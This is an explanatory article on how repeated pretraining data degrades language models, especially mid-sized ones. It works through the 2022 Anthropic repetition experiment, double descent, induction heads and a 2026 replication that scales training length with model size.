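# Repeated Training Data and Why It Can Harm Mid-Sized Language Models Most

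## What repeated data is, and how its harm is measured

Repeated data is text that appears more than once in a language model's training data. Some repetition is accidental, because the web holds many copies of the same page and the software that removes duplicates misses some of them. Developers also often repeat their best sources deliberately. A few repeats usually do little harm, but under certain conditions repetition makes a model worse at predicting text it has never seen. In the experiments that first mapped this effect, the damage occurred mainly in mid-sized models.

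The best-known example comes from *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, a 2022 paper by Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained a model with 800 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned. Nine tenths of its training text was fresh, and the other tenth came from a small pool of documents that the model saw about 100 times. On new text, the model did only slightly better than one with 340 million parameters, less than half its size. They judged that leaving out the repeated tenth would have done far less harm. A larger pool shown fewer times did less damage, and so did a tiny pool shown many more times.

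### Tokens, training and loss

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. For example, the name "Potter" may split into "Pot" and "ter". The corpus that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues prepared for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) had 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

Pretraining is the long first stage of a model's training, in which it works through an enormous body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. One full pass through a set of documents is called an epoch.

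The score for each prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is the average of these scores, measured in nats (natural-log units), and lower is better. A model that gives the correct token a probability of one half scores 0.69 nats, and one that gives it a probability of 1 scores 0. Giving equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would score 10.8 nats. A loss of 2.42 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 9% on the correct token, which is reasonably good because most sentences can continue in many ways.

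Training loss is the model's average loss on the text it is learning from, and test loss is its average loss on text that researchers kept out of training. When nothing in the corpus appears twice, the two stay close because every training passage is new when the model reaches it. For this reason, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) used a smoothed training loss to estimate test loss. When passages repeat, a model can push its loss on them toward zero while its loss on new text stays the same or rises.

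### Why text repeats

Many pretraining corpora consist mostly of web pages, which are heavily duplicated. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 started deduplication with 38.7 billion web documents, and a search for exact copies flagged 67% of them. *Olmo 3* (2025) attributes the duplication to repeated crawls of the same site, near-copies on several sites, and boilerplate such as headers and footers. After two more rounds, one for near-identical documents and one for repeated passages, 9.7 billion remained.

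No filter of this kind catches every duplicate. Exact matching misses pages that share a template and differ only in a date or a place name, and looser matching misses pages that fall below its similarity threshold. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found a single 61-word passage about wedding design 61,036 times in C4, a standard web corpus whose makers had already deduplicated it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that a second, more careful deduplication of C4 reduced memorization of passages with up to about 100 copies in the original corpus but did not help with passages that had more, probably because different reasonable definitions of "duplicate" each miss some copies.

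Developers also add repetition back on purpose. The Olmo 3 team, after cleaning its corpus, drew 152 billion training tokens from a collection of mathematical web pages that held only 34.1 billion, so the average token appeared about four and a half times. The team kept any one domain to roughly four to seven repeats. Developers also repeat data when suitable text is scarce. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus limited to public-domain and openly licensed text. Its makers planned to repeat small, good sources up to six times over a run of one trillion tokens. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, consider the stock of high-quality public text already exhausted for the largest models, which leaves developers little choice but to repeat some of it.

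These planned repeats show the model the same text far fewer times than the Anthropic experiment, which repeated data a hundred times. Accidental duplicates can appear far more often, but each one usually covers very little text.

### Pool, repeat count and fraction

The number of repeats therefore means little until one also knows how much text repeats. Three quantities pin this down. The repeated pool is the set of distinct documents that the model sees more than once. The repeat count, R, is the number of times each of those documents appears; Hernandez and colleagues call it "repeated epochs", since the model makes R passes through the pool while it sees everything else once. The repeated fraction, f, is the share of all training tokens that comes from the pool, counting every copy. If the pool holds D tokens and the whole run uses T tokens, then

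R × D = f × T.

Suppose a run uses 100 billion tokens and f is 10%. It then has 10 billion tokens to spend on repeats, and it can spend them in very different ways:

| Pool as a share of training tokens | Pool size | Repeat count R | Tokens spent on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 billion | 2 | 10 billion |
| 1% | 1 billion | 10 | 10 billion |
| 0.1% | 100 million | 100 | 10 billion |
| 0.01% | 10 million | 1,000 | 10 billion |

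Each of these runs uses the same amount of compute and includes the same 90 billion tokens of fresh text. The total amount of distinct text falls only slightly down the table, from 95 billion tokens to just over 90 billion. If the harm came only from having less distinct text, it would rise slowly and steadily down the table. Instead, the harm to the 800-million-parameter model peaked at around 100 repeats, so the way the repeats are concentrated must matter in itself.

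The same notation covers experiments that repeat an entire corpus. There f is 100%, and R is simply the number of epochs.

### Turning loss into effective model size

A rise in test loss of a few hundredths of a nat is hard to interpret on its own. Researchers make sense of it by comparing it with the benefit of building a bigger model, which is remarkably regular. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the test loss of models with N parameters, trained on ample text, with the formula

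L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.

This is a power law, so multiplying N by a given factor always multiplies the loss by a corresponding factor. For example, doubling N multiplies the loss by about 0.95, whatever the starting size. The relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a model whose loss is above the trend is easy to spot.

The formula gives 2.42 nats for a model of 800 million parameters and 2.55 for one of 400 million. Now imagine that repeated data leaves an 800-million-parameter model at 2.50. Solving the formula for N gives

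N = 8.8 × 10¹³ / 2.50^(1/0.076) ≈ 510 million.

The model still has 800 million parameters and takes as much compute to run, but it predicts new text only as well as a 510-million-parameter model trained on unique text. Its effective model size is therefore 510 million parameters, or 0.64 times its real size.

The constants do not transfer between studies because they depend on the vocabulary and on how the text splits into tokens. Each study therefore needs its own fitted curve and its own control models, trained without the added repeats. Hernandez and colleagues put typical losses for their 800-million- and 400-million-parameter models at roughly 2.0 and 2.2 nats.

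Effective size also makes small differences look large. On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, a 1% rise in loss removes about 12% of the effective parameters, and a rise of only about 5% halves them. The halving is accurate, since undoing that 5% rise would take a model twice as big, but a reader who sees only the halving may think the model is much worse than it is.

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, is roughly 6 × N × T for a model with N parameters trained on T tokens. A fixed amount of compute can therefore train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find the best balance and concluded that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. They recommend 8.0 billion tokens for a 400-million-parameter model and 20.2 billion for a one-billion-parameter model, or about 20 tokens per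 parameter. The rule is often called Chinchilla, after the model they built to test it. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, noticed that the original parameter counts could be interpreted in three ways, which differed by up to 15.2%. They redid the analysis under each interpretation, and the ratio stayed close to 20.

The Anthropic team trained its models before this rule appeared and gave each one 100 billion tokens. For the 800-million-parameter model, that is 125 tokens per parameter, about six times the recommended amount. Chudnovsky and colleagues instead scaled the amount of training text with model size and measured harm in compute. Their measure, compute-equivalent loss (CEL), is based on a curve fitted to runs without repeats. If a run with repeats used C units of compute and, according to the curve, C* units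 would have reached the same test loss without repeats, then CEL = 1 − C*/C. A run that used 100 units to reach a loss that would have taken 80 without repeats has a CEL of 0.20, meaning it wasted a fifth of its compute.

### Double descent

Damage that peaks at intermediate model sizes has a precedent in double descent, a curve in which test error falls, climbs to a peak, and then falls again as a model grows. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) named this curve and used it to combine the U-shaped error curve of textbook statistics with the observation that very large neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still do well on new data. In the textbook account, error is high both for models too small to capture the pattern in their data and for models so large that they also fit the accidents of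 their training examples.

The peak occurs at the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model is just large enough to fit its training set exactly. Belkin and colleagues trained a simple type of network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and varied the number of features it could combine. With 10,000 features, as many as there were images, the network fitted all the training images but was useless on new ones. With more features, its accuracy on new images rose sharply and overtook that of the best small network.

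At the threshold there is essentially one way to fit every training example, and it is usually jagged. A larger model can fit the examples exactly in many ways, and the usual training methods tend to settle on a smooth one. *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, illustrates this by drawing a curve through a handful of points. A polynomial of degree 1,000, far more flexible than the points require, passes through all of them and still stays close to the true curve. The post recommends going "all in" on overfitting, because the problems come from "barely overfitting".

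Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same shape in modern networks, including transformers (the design behind today's language models) trained to translate. They also found that test error can follow this shape during a single training run. They explain this through effective model complexity, the largest number of training examples that a given training procedure can fit with almost no error. Longer training raises that number, so it can pass the size of the training set partway through a run. In their image experiments, this happened in large networks, whose test error fell, rose and fell again. Small networks never reached that point and kept improving. Medium-sized networks had only just fitted their training set when the run ended, and their error fell and then rose without falling again. This is probably the closest classical parallel to the claim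 that repetition hurts mid-sized language models most.

The parallel has limits. Nakkiran and colleagues saw the clearest peaks when they deliberately mislabeled some of the training images, although a few peaks appeared with clean labels too. OpenAI's *deep double descent*, a summary of the same work, ties the effect to training without early stopping or regularization. Regularization is any technique that discourages overfitting, such as weight decay, which penalizes large weights. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) notes that mathematicians can describe the peak rigorously in simple cases such as linear regression but still lack a complete theory.

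*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that ordinary language models generally show no double descent as they grow. Early stopping and similar features of their training may be the reason. Another likely reason is that a corpus of unique text is much too large for the model to fit exactly, so the model never gets near the threshold where double descent occurs. But a model that could never fit 100 billion unique tokens may well be able to fit 100 million tokens repeated 100 times.

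### Memorization and induction heads

A model that fits the pool in this way has memorized it, meaning that its loss on those passages is low but the gain does not carry over to new text. A general circuit is a mechanism inside the network that works on text about any subject. Researchers who study the harm of repetition want to know whether memorizing the pool uses up capacity that general circuits need. The circuit they have examined most closely is the induction head.

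Induction heads matter because of in-context learning, in which a model uses information in the prompt to predict better, without any change to its weights. Tokens late in a document are easier to predict than early ones because the model has more context. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured this effect by subtracting the average loss at the 50th token from the average loss at the 500th.

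The circuit needs two attention heads, components that let each position in a text draw information from earlier positions. Take a passage that mentions "Mrs Potter" and, some sentences later, reaches the token "Pot" again:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the position after it. The position that holds "ter" now also carries a record that "Pot" came just before.
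2. At the second "Pot", a head in a later layer attends to positions whose record matches the current token. The match is at "ter", so the head copies "ter" forward and raises its probability as the next token.

The second of these is the induction head. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer would not be enough, because "ter" and the later "Pot" share no information until the first step has linked them.

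A model that had memorized the Harry Potter books could also complete the name from an association stored in its weights. An invented surname would distinguish copying from memorization. If "Zelbrick" appears once in a story, an induction head can complete it the second time, but memorized text can't help. Olsson and colleagues extended this idea by testing heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and also makes the model more likely to output the attended token next. The strength of this attention is the head's prefix-matching score.

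How much of in-context learning depends on induction heads is less certain. When Olsson and colleagues disabled these heads in small models, in-context learning dropped sharply, which is direct causal evidence. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the heads and the ability appear together early in training. Hernandez and colleagues later found that repeated data can damage induction heads out of proportion to its effect on test loss, but how much that damage harms a large model depends on a connection that the disabling experiments established only in small ones.

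## The 2022 Anthropic experiment: one tenth of the tokens repeated

Hernandez and colleagues wanted to measure the effect of repetition separately from the quality or subject of the repeated text. They trained every model in their main experiment on 100 billion tokens. Most of the text appeared once, and the rest came from a pool of repeated documents that they drew at random from the same collection. The repeated documents therefore had the same mix of subjects and styles as the others and differed only in how often they appeared. The test set also came from this collection but contained none of the repeated documents.

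### How the runs differed

The collection held about 400 billion tokens. Filtered web pages made up 55% of it, books 32%, and smaller sources such as Wikipedia and Stack Exchange the rest. A run needed only a quarter of this, so the team had enough text to avoid reusing any. Some accidental duplicates must have remained, but they cannot explain why the runs with deliberate repeats did worse, because the control runs drew on the same collection.

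The team varied model size over about three orders of magnitude, up to roughly one billion parameters, and pool size over about two and a half orders of magnitude. The repeated fraction ranged from 1% to 90%. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, the pool size and the repeated fraction together determine the repeat count.

The training settings came from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an Anthropic paper in which Askell, Bai and colleagues trained models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Those models read text in sequences of 8,192 tokens, which probably explains two unusual repeat counts in the 2022 results, 122 and 1,220. A pool of 10,000 full sequences holds 81.9 million tokens, so it takes about 122 repeats to reach 10 billion tokens. A pool of 1,000 sequences takes about 1,220. If so, the 2022 paper's best-known case, 0.1% of the data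 repeated 100 times, is a rounded version of 0.08% repeated 122 times.

Most of the results below are multipliers, calculated by dividing a model's effective size by its real size. A multiplier of 1 means the repeats did no harm.

### The worst repeat count

When 10% of the training tokens were repeated data, harm first grew and then shrank as the repeat count rose, and the 800-million-parameter model did worst at roughly 100 repeats. The body of the paper compares this damaged model to one with 340 million parameters, while the abstract gives 400 million. The two figures are compatible because the damaged model did slightly better than the 340-million-parameter one, and 400 million is a convenient round figure for "half".

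A rough calculation supports the researchers' judgment that leaving out the repeated tenth would have been much better. Kaplan and colleagues found that when the amount of text limits performance, loss is proportional to the number of training tokens raised to the power −0.095. Removing a tenth of the text would then raise the loss by about 1%, which on their model-size curve is equivalent to losing about 12% of the effective parameters. Using those tokens for 100 repeats of a small pool instead reduced the model's effective parameters by half or more. The constants come from a different set of models, but they would have to be badly wrong to eliminate a difference this large.

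The team also tracked each model's loss on the pool. With few repeats, this loss stayed well above zero because the model had not memorized the passages. It fell toward zero as the repeat count rose, and test loss was worst at about the point where pool loss got close to zero. This fits the pattern of double descent, except that the model can just fit the pool, a tiny part of the training text, rather than all of it.

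Hernandez and colleagues suggest that developers treat a loss approaching zero on a repeated source as a warning sign. Developers would also need to know the size of the source, because a model that sees a tiny pool thousands of times also reaches a loss near zero on it, and in the experiment such models were harmed much less. The coincidence of near-zero loss and harm also does not show that memorizing the pool caused the harm. The team suspected that it did, because memorization at the peak would use up a large share of the model's capacity, and they supported this with a short calculation of what a model gains and loses by memorizing.

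### How the loss moves during a run

At higher repeated fractions, the process could be seen while a single model trained. With 90% of the tokens repeated, and a repeat count between 100 and 10,000, the test loss fell, rose and then fell again. At 50%, the test loss had a long plateau instead of a rise. These rises and plateaus also occurred as the loss on the repeated data approached zero, and the team treats the plateau as a weaker form of the same double descent.

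Within a run, the repeat count grows in proportion to training time. A run with a final count of 1,000 passes through the pool once every 100 million tokens, so the model has seen each repeated document about 10 times after 1 billion tokens and about 100 times after 10 billion. A single run thus covers every lower repeat count before reaching its final one, while the pool stays the same size. If there is a worst stage of memorization, a long enough run will enter it and may get past it.

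Whether a model gets through this stage depends partly on when training stops. Some of the models that look permanently harmed in the Anthropic experiment may have stopped training near their worst point, like the medium-sized image networks that Nakkiran and colleagues trained.

The curves at a repeated fraction of 90% are the paper's clearest evidence of double descent, but they come from an extreme case. Each run contains only about 10 billion tokens of fresh text, so part of its poor final loss reflects a shortage of distinct text. That shortage does not explain why the loss rises midway and then falls, since the supply of fresh text stays constant throughout. The argument for double descent in the main result, at 10%, is less direct because it depends on the peak across repeat counts and on the loss on the pool.

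### What "mid-sized" means

The claim about mid-sized models comes from comparing models of different sizes at the same repeat count. At 1,220 repeats and a repeated fraction of 10%, models with 10 million to 100 million parameters had a multiplier of about 0.55, while a model with one billion parameters had a multiplier of about 0.8. The total token count was also fixed, so every model had the same amount of repeated text to memorize, a pool of about 8 million tokens.

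At 122 repeats, the pool was ten times larger and the dip moved to larger models. Models below about 100 million parameters stayed fairly close to the normal trend. The losses of larger models deviated from it, and the dip centered on about one billion parameters. This was roughly the largest size tested, so the experiment did not show whether still larger models recover at 122 repeats. The full pattern, in which damage grows with size and then shrinks, comes from runs with far more repeats.

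Whether a model counts as "mid-sized" therefore depends on the number of repeats as well as its parameter count. When repeated data fills a tenth of its training, an 800-million-parameter model is in the middle of the harmful range at 100 repeats. At 10 repeats it counts as small and is harmed little, and at 10,000 it counts as large and has mostly recovered.

The dip is a shortfall from what a model of a given size should achieve, so a bigger model may still predict better than a smaller one. At 1,220 repeats, the multipliers give a 10-million-parameter model an effective size of 5.5 million, a 100-million-parameter model 55 million and a one-billion-parameter model 800 million. On these figures, the bigger model still predicts better each time. The effect Hernandez and colleagues report across model sizes is therefore milder than classical double descent, in which the test error itself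 rises.

On Kaplan and colleagues' curve, a multiplier of 0.55 corresponds to a loss about 5% above normal, and a multiplier of 0.8 to a loss about 2% above normal. Hernandez and colleagues' rough losses for models with 400 million and 800 million parameters imply a steeper curve, on which the same multipliers correspond to losses about 9% and 3% above normal.

### The band of damage

To summarize how the harmful range moves, the team marked every combination of model size and repeat count that showed at least half of the maximum damage. On a chart with size on one axis and repeats on the other, these combinations form a diagonal band. A power law describes each edge:

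E = k × N^α

Here N is the number of parameters, E is the repeat count, and k is 4.2 × 10⁶ at one edge and 5.1 × 10⁷ at the other. The paper's table lists the exponents as 56 and 50, which cannot be right. Raising ten million to the fiftieth power gives a 351-digit number, and a positive exponent would mean that larger models tolerate more repeats before the damage starts, the opposite of what the team observed. The intended values are almost certainly −0.56 and −0.50, an inference that the results strongly support.

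With these exponents, the band has the following edges:

| Model size | Lower edge (repeats) | Upper edge (repeats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 500 | 16,000 |
| 100 million | 140 | 5,100 |
| 1 billion | 38 | 1,600 |
| 10 billion | 11 | 510 |
| 175 billion | 2 | 120 |

The last two rows are for models larger than any in the experiment. Within the tested range, the numbers agree well with the results above. A count of 1,220 falls inside the band for models of 10 million and 100 million parameters, which suffered badly at that count. A count of 122 falls just below the band for a model of 100 million parameters, about where the losses began to depart from the trend. The bottom row matches the team's extrapolation that only two repeats could noticeably harm a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of 2020.

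The same formulas show how wide the band is at a fixed repeat count. For 122 repeats, solving for N gives

lower edge: N = (4.2 × 10⁶ / 122)^(1/0.56) ≈ 130 million

upper edge: N = (5.1 × 10⁷ / 122)² ≈ 175 billion.

This calculation does not appear in the paper and depends on the corrected exponents. If it is roughly right, the "middle" at 122 repeats spans a more than thousandfold range of model sizes. That is about as wide as the whole range the team tested, but it starts well inside the tested range and extends far beyond it.

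At the repeat counts that developers choose, the band shifts to even larger models. For 10 repeats, the formulas place it between about 11 billion and 26 trillion parameters. An experiment with models of up to one billion parameters provides very little evidence about that range. A developer working within it would probably see only that repetition harms larger models more, because the models large enough to recover would be too large to train.

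Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their fits are noisy, and one reported result shows how far off they can be. At 1,220 repeats, the one-billion-parameter model had a multiplier of 0.8, meaning it lost 20% of its effective size. The worst models lost 45%, so this model had less than half of the maximum damage at that repeat count and should lie outside the band. But the formula puts the band's upper edge at about 1.7 billion parameters, which would place the model inside it. An error of about a factor of two is small on a chart that covers several orders of magnitude, but it matters when judging whether a particular model is at risk.

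Noise in the exponent affects the prediction for GPT-3-sized models less than one might expect. If the lower edge still passes through 38 repeats at one billion parameters but the true exponent is −0.45, the threshold at 175 billion parameters is 3.7 repeats instead of about 2. If the true exponent is −0.65, the threshold is 1.3 repeats.

A bigger problem is that the prediction assumes 100 billion training tokens. A 175-billion-parameter model would then get about 0.6 tokens per parameter, while the Chinchilla rule recommends 20, or 3.5 trillion tokens. The team noted that the harmful region would shift for models trained on the recommended amount of text, and that training beyond the peak helps. They still advised developers of very large models to be careful about overfitting high-quality sources such as Wikipedia and books. The two-repeat figure is best read as a reason to test large models,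 as later researchers did by repeating whole corpora.

### Python code

The team also trained models on Python code, with half of the tokens repeated, to test whether the harm was specific to natural language. Harm again peaked at an intermediate repeat count, which depended on model size. This makes it less likely that the effect comes from something particular to English prose, although Python is still text and the models had the same design.

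The comparison is slightly less clean than the one with ordinary text. The team had 45 billion tokens of Python and passed over them 2.2 times to reach the usual training length, so even the text counted as unrepeated was not always new to the model. The main results suggest that a couple of passes over this much code should do little harm to models of this size, so the peak probably does not depend on the extra passes.

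To see how far the damage spread, the team also measured loss on Python code for models trained on ordinary text, with and without repeats. The models trained with repeats did slightly worse on code than expected from their loss on ordinary text. This extra harm was noisy and appeared mainly when repeats made up 50% to 90% of the training tokens. The models' ability to copy from earlier in the same passage suffered much more, and at much lower repeated fractions.

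### Does fine-tuning repair the damage?

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model before using it, which means training it further on a smaller or more specialized body of text. If fine-tuning undid the harm from repeated data, the problem would matter less in practice.

To test whether the harm lasts through fine-tuning, Hernandez and colleagues pretrained one set of models on unique text and another on text with many repeats, using a repeat count chosen to do the most harm. They then fine-tuned both sets on Python without deliberate repeats. The models pretrained on repeated data remained worse, with an effective size about 1.6 times smaller. They also did worse than models trained only on Python. The gap was widest during the first several billion tokens of fine-tuning and narrowed later.

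Pretraining normally gives a model a head start on a new task, so it is surprising for a pretrained model to do worse than one trained from scratch. During fine-tuning the models also forgot the repeated pool. If the only problem had been that the memorized passages took up capacity, forgetting them should have freed it and let the models catch up quickly. Their slow recovery suggests that pretraining on the repeats had also harmed the rest of the network, either because useful mechanisms had failed to form or because they had formed in a way that further training could not easily change. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

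The size of the effect is hard to apply to ordinary training. The paper gives the repeated fraction in this test as 50% in one place and 90% in another. At 50%, the model would have seen about 50 billion fresh tokens before fine-tuning, but at 90% it would have seen only about 10 billion, and more of the deficit could come from a lack of distinct text. Both figures are far above the 10% in the main experiment, so the result does not show that harm from a modest amount of repetition persists after fine-tuning.

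### What the experiment left open

All of these results are measurements of loss. The team did not test whether the damaged models were worse at tasks such as answering questions or summarizing. Models with lower loss are usually more capable, but halving a model's effective size does not necessarily halve its performance on any particular task. An ability that relies heavily on copying from context might decline more than the average loss suggests, and one that relies on stored facts might decline less.

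The team also did not test regularization, which might have reduced the harm considerably. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues later found, in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), that strong weight decay reduced overfitting from repeated data by about 70%. They repeated all of a model's training data, so the figure may not apply when a small pool of repeated text is mixed with fresh text. Still, their finding suggests that the height of the 2022 peak depends on the training settings as well as the data.

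The experiment's most important limitation is its fixed training length of 100 billion tokens. Chudnovsky and colleagues object that this grossly overtrained the small models and undertrained the large ones. They are right about the small models, but the large models in the experiment also received more than the recommended amount. A model with 10 million parameters received 10,000 tokens per parameter, 500 times the recommended amount, and one with a billion parameters received 100, five times the recommended amount. Only a model with more than 5 billion parameters would have received too few.

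All the models trained on the same number of tokens, which still makes the results across sizes hard to interpret. The one-billion-parameter model recovered at 1,220 repeats and a 100-million-parameter model did not, but the larger model also received a tenth as many tokens per parameter. Both trained on the same repeated pool of about 8 million tokens, which amounted to 0.08 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and 0.008 for the larger. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the harmful range depends on model size itself or on how long a model trains relative to its size.

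## The 2026 repeat, with training length scaled to model size

To separate model size from training length, Chudnovsky and colleagues gave each model an amount of text proportional to its parameter count. Their standard was the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, and they also trained models on a quarter, half, twice and four times that much. (The 2026 paper's introduction gives the 2022 budget as 300 billion tokens per model. This is a slip for 100 billion, the figure that appears later in the same paper.)

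The team trained six models with 34 million to 344 million parameters, using the design of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The text came from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a deduplicated collection of educational web pages. Repeated documents made up 10% of the training tokens in every run, as in the best-known 2022 runs. The team repeated documents up to 20,000 times and shuffled the copies randomly among the fresh documents. Before choosing any of the pools of training documents, the team set aside about 150 million tokens to measure test loss.

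Scaling the training text changes what a repeat count means. Let m be the training length as a multiple of the Chinchilla amount. A model with N parameters then trains on 20 × m × N tokens and spends a tenth of them on repeats, so its pool holds

D = 2 × m × N / R.

In 2022, the pool for 100 repeats at this repeated fraction was 100 million tokens for every model. In 2026, with m = 1, the pool for 100 repeats was 0.02 tokens per parameter, or 680,000 tokens for the smallest model and 6.9 million for the largest. If harm depended only on the size of the pool relative to the model, every model trained at the same ratio would do worst at the same repeat count.

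### The worst repeat count falls as models grow

The most harmful repeat count fell steeply as model size increased. The 34-million-parameter model did worst at about 1,400 repeats of a pool of 50,000 tokens, and the 344-million-parameter model at about 155 repeats of 4.5 million tokens. In all 25 combinations of model size and training length that the team completed, test loss peaked at an intermediate repeat count. The peak was 1.0% to 4.2% above the loss of a matching run without repeats, with a median of 3.1%.

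The true peak could fall between two of the repeat counts tested, so the team estimated its position by fitting a bell curve to the rise in loss, with repeats on a logarithmic scale. They then fitted a power law to these positions:

worst repeat count = 2.31 × 10¹⁰ × N^−0.96.

The exponent is close to −1, so doubling a model's size roughly halves its worst repeat count.

This agrees well with the 2022 results, considering how much the two experiments differ. With the corrected exponents, the 2022 band of heavy damage runs from about 250 to 8,700 repeats for a 34-million-parameter model and from about 70 to 2,750 for a 344-million-parameter one. Each model's 2026 peak lies within its band. For an 800-million-parameter model, the 2026 formula puts the worst damage at 66 repeats, while Hernandez and colleagues found it at roughly 100.

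Across a sixteenfold range of training lengths, the most harmful repeat count mostly stayed near the same trend in model size. This suggests that it depends much more on model size than on tokens per parameter. The evidence comes mainly from the smaller models, because the team trained the largest one at only one length.

This result fits poorly with the simple idea that damage peaks when the pool just fills a model's fixed storage space. At a given repeat count, a longer run has a proportionally larger pool. For the 34-million-parameter model, 1,400 repeats means a pool of about 12,000 tokens in the shortest run and 190,000 in the longest, yet the harm is near its worst in both. Perhaps longer training lets a model memorize more text, or perhaps harm depends more on how often each passage is repeated than on how much text there is to store.

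### How a small rise in loss becomes a third of the compute

A 1% to 4% rise in loss can be equivalent to losing a large amount of compute. Chudnovsky and colleagues calculated this equivalent by adapting a measure that other researchers had developed for improvements to AI systems. For example, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes how to estimate the "compute-equivalent gain" of an enhancement added after training by finding a small model with the enhancement that outperforms a larger one without it, then comparing their training compute. Compute-equivalent loss (CEL) applies the same idea to damage and gives the share of a run's training compute that was wasted.

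To calculate it, they fitted a curve to the six models trained without repeats at 20 tokens per parameter:

L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵ × C^−0.317.

Here C is training compute, measured in arithmetic operations. The constant 2.365 is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The other term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as compute grows.

For the 344-million-parameter model, C is 120 × N², or about 1.42 × 10¹⁹ operations. The curve gives a reducible loss of 0.564 nats and a total of 2.929. The reported CEL of 0.33 implies that the run at the worst repeat count ended at about 3.005. Solving the curve for the compute that reaches this loss without repeats gives

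C* = (6.647 × 10⁵ / (3.005 − 2.365))^(1/0.317) ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁸,

which is 67% of what the run used.

The loss rose by 0.076 nats, which is 2.6% of the total loss but 13.5% of the reducible part, the only part that more compute can lower. Cutting the reducible part by 1% takes about 3% more compute, so undoing the 13.5% rise takes about 1.5 times as much compute. This means the run wasted about a third of its compute.

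If a model had learned nothing from the repeated tenth of its text, but had not been harmed by it either, the run would have wasted roughly a tenth of its compute. At their worst repeat counts, all six models wasted between 19% and 33%, so the repeated text reduced what they gained from the other 90%.

These losses correspond to smaller changes in effective model size. When training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so 67% of the compute is enough to train a model with 82% of the parameters. The damaged 344-million-parameter model performed like one with about 280 million. The best-known 2022 model lost more than half its effective size, but the comparison is loose because the 2022 control models all trained on 100 billion tokens, regardless of size.

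### Do mid-sized models still suffer most?

In the 2026 experiment, the harm from repetition does not peak at intermediate model sizes when each model is at its own worst repeat count. The CEL values below come from the paper. The repeat counts are calculated from its formula, and the rises in loss are calculated by working backward through its fitted curve.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Worst repeat count | CEL | Rise in loss (nats) | Rise as a share of reducible loss |
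|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | 0.68 billion | 1,360 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 7% |
| 48 million | 0.96 billion | 980 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 7% |
| 63 million | 1.26 billion | 750 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 8% |
| 93 million | 1.86 billion | 520 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 8% |
| 153 million | 3.06 billion | 320 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 344 million | 6.88 billion | 150 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 14% |

Repeating data wasted the most compute for the largest model, but it raised the loss, measured in nats, most for the smallest. The measures disagree because larger models are on a flatter part of the curve, where even a small rise in loss takes a lot of compute to undo. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) makes a related point about gains, which is that a compute multiplier measured at one scale may not hold at another. The claim that damage rises with size is therefore about wasted compute, and a developer who cares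 about the loss itself could draw the opposite conclusion from the same runs.

The upward trend in CEL depends on the curve having a floor. A power law without one, drawn through the smallest and largest control models, would reverse the trend, giving a CEL of about 0.28 for the smallest model and 0.21 for the largest. But it would miss the 93-million-parameter control by about 0.2 nats, while the team's curve matches all six controls to within about 0.015 nats. The upward trend is therefore probably real over this range. The individual values are less certain, because an error of 0.015 nats could put the largest model's CEL anywhere from 0.28 to 0.38 and the smallest model's between about 0.17 and 0.20. The large models are closer to the floor on the paper's own curve, although the paper attributes more uncertainty to the small models because it says they are closer.

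The 2026 results are consistent with the mid-size dip of 2022, because the two experiments compare models differently. On the chart of model size against repeat count, the most damaging count for each model size lies on a ridge along the diagonal band of damage. Chudnovsky and colleagues compared models along the top of this ridge. Hernandez and colleagues found the dip by holding the repeat count fixed, which cuts across the ridge, so damage rises and then falls as models grow. At 1,220 repeats, the 2026 formula puts the top of the ridge at about 38 million parameters, within the range of 10 million to 100 million where damage to the 2022 models was greatest at that count.

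It is less clear whether the 2026 models would show the same dip, because the paper's analysis compares model sizes only at each one's worst repeat count. At 500 repeats, the formula puts the ridge at 96 million parameters, near the middle of the range tested. That count is about a factor of three away from the worst counts of both the smallest and largest models. For the 93-million-parameter model to have the highest CEL there, the largest model's CEL would have to fall from 0.33 at its worst count to below 0.21 at 500 repeats.

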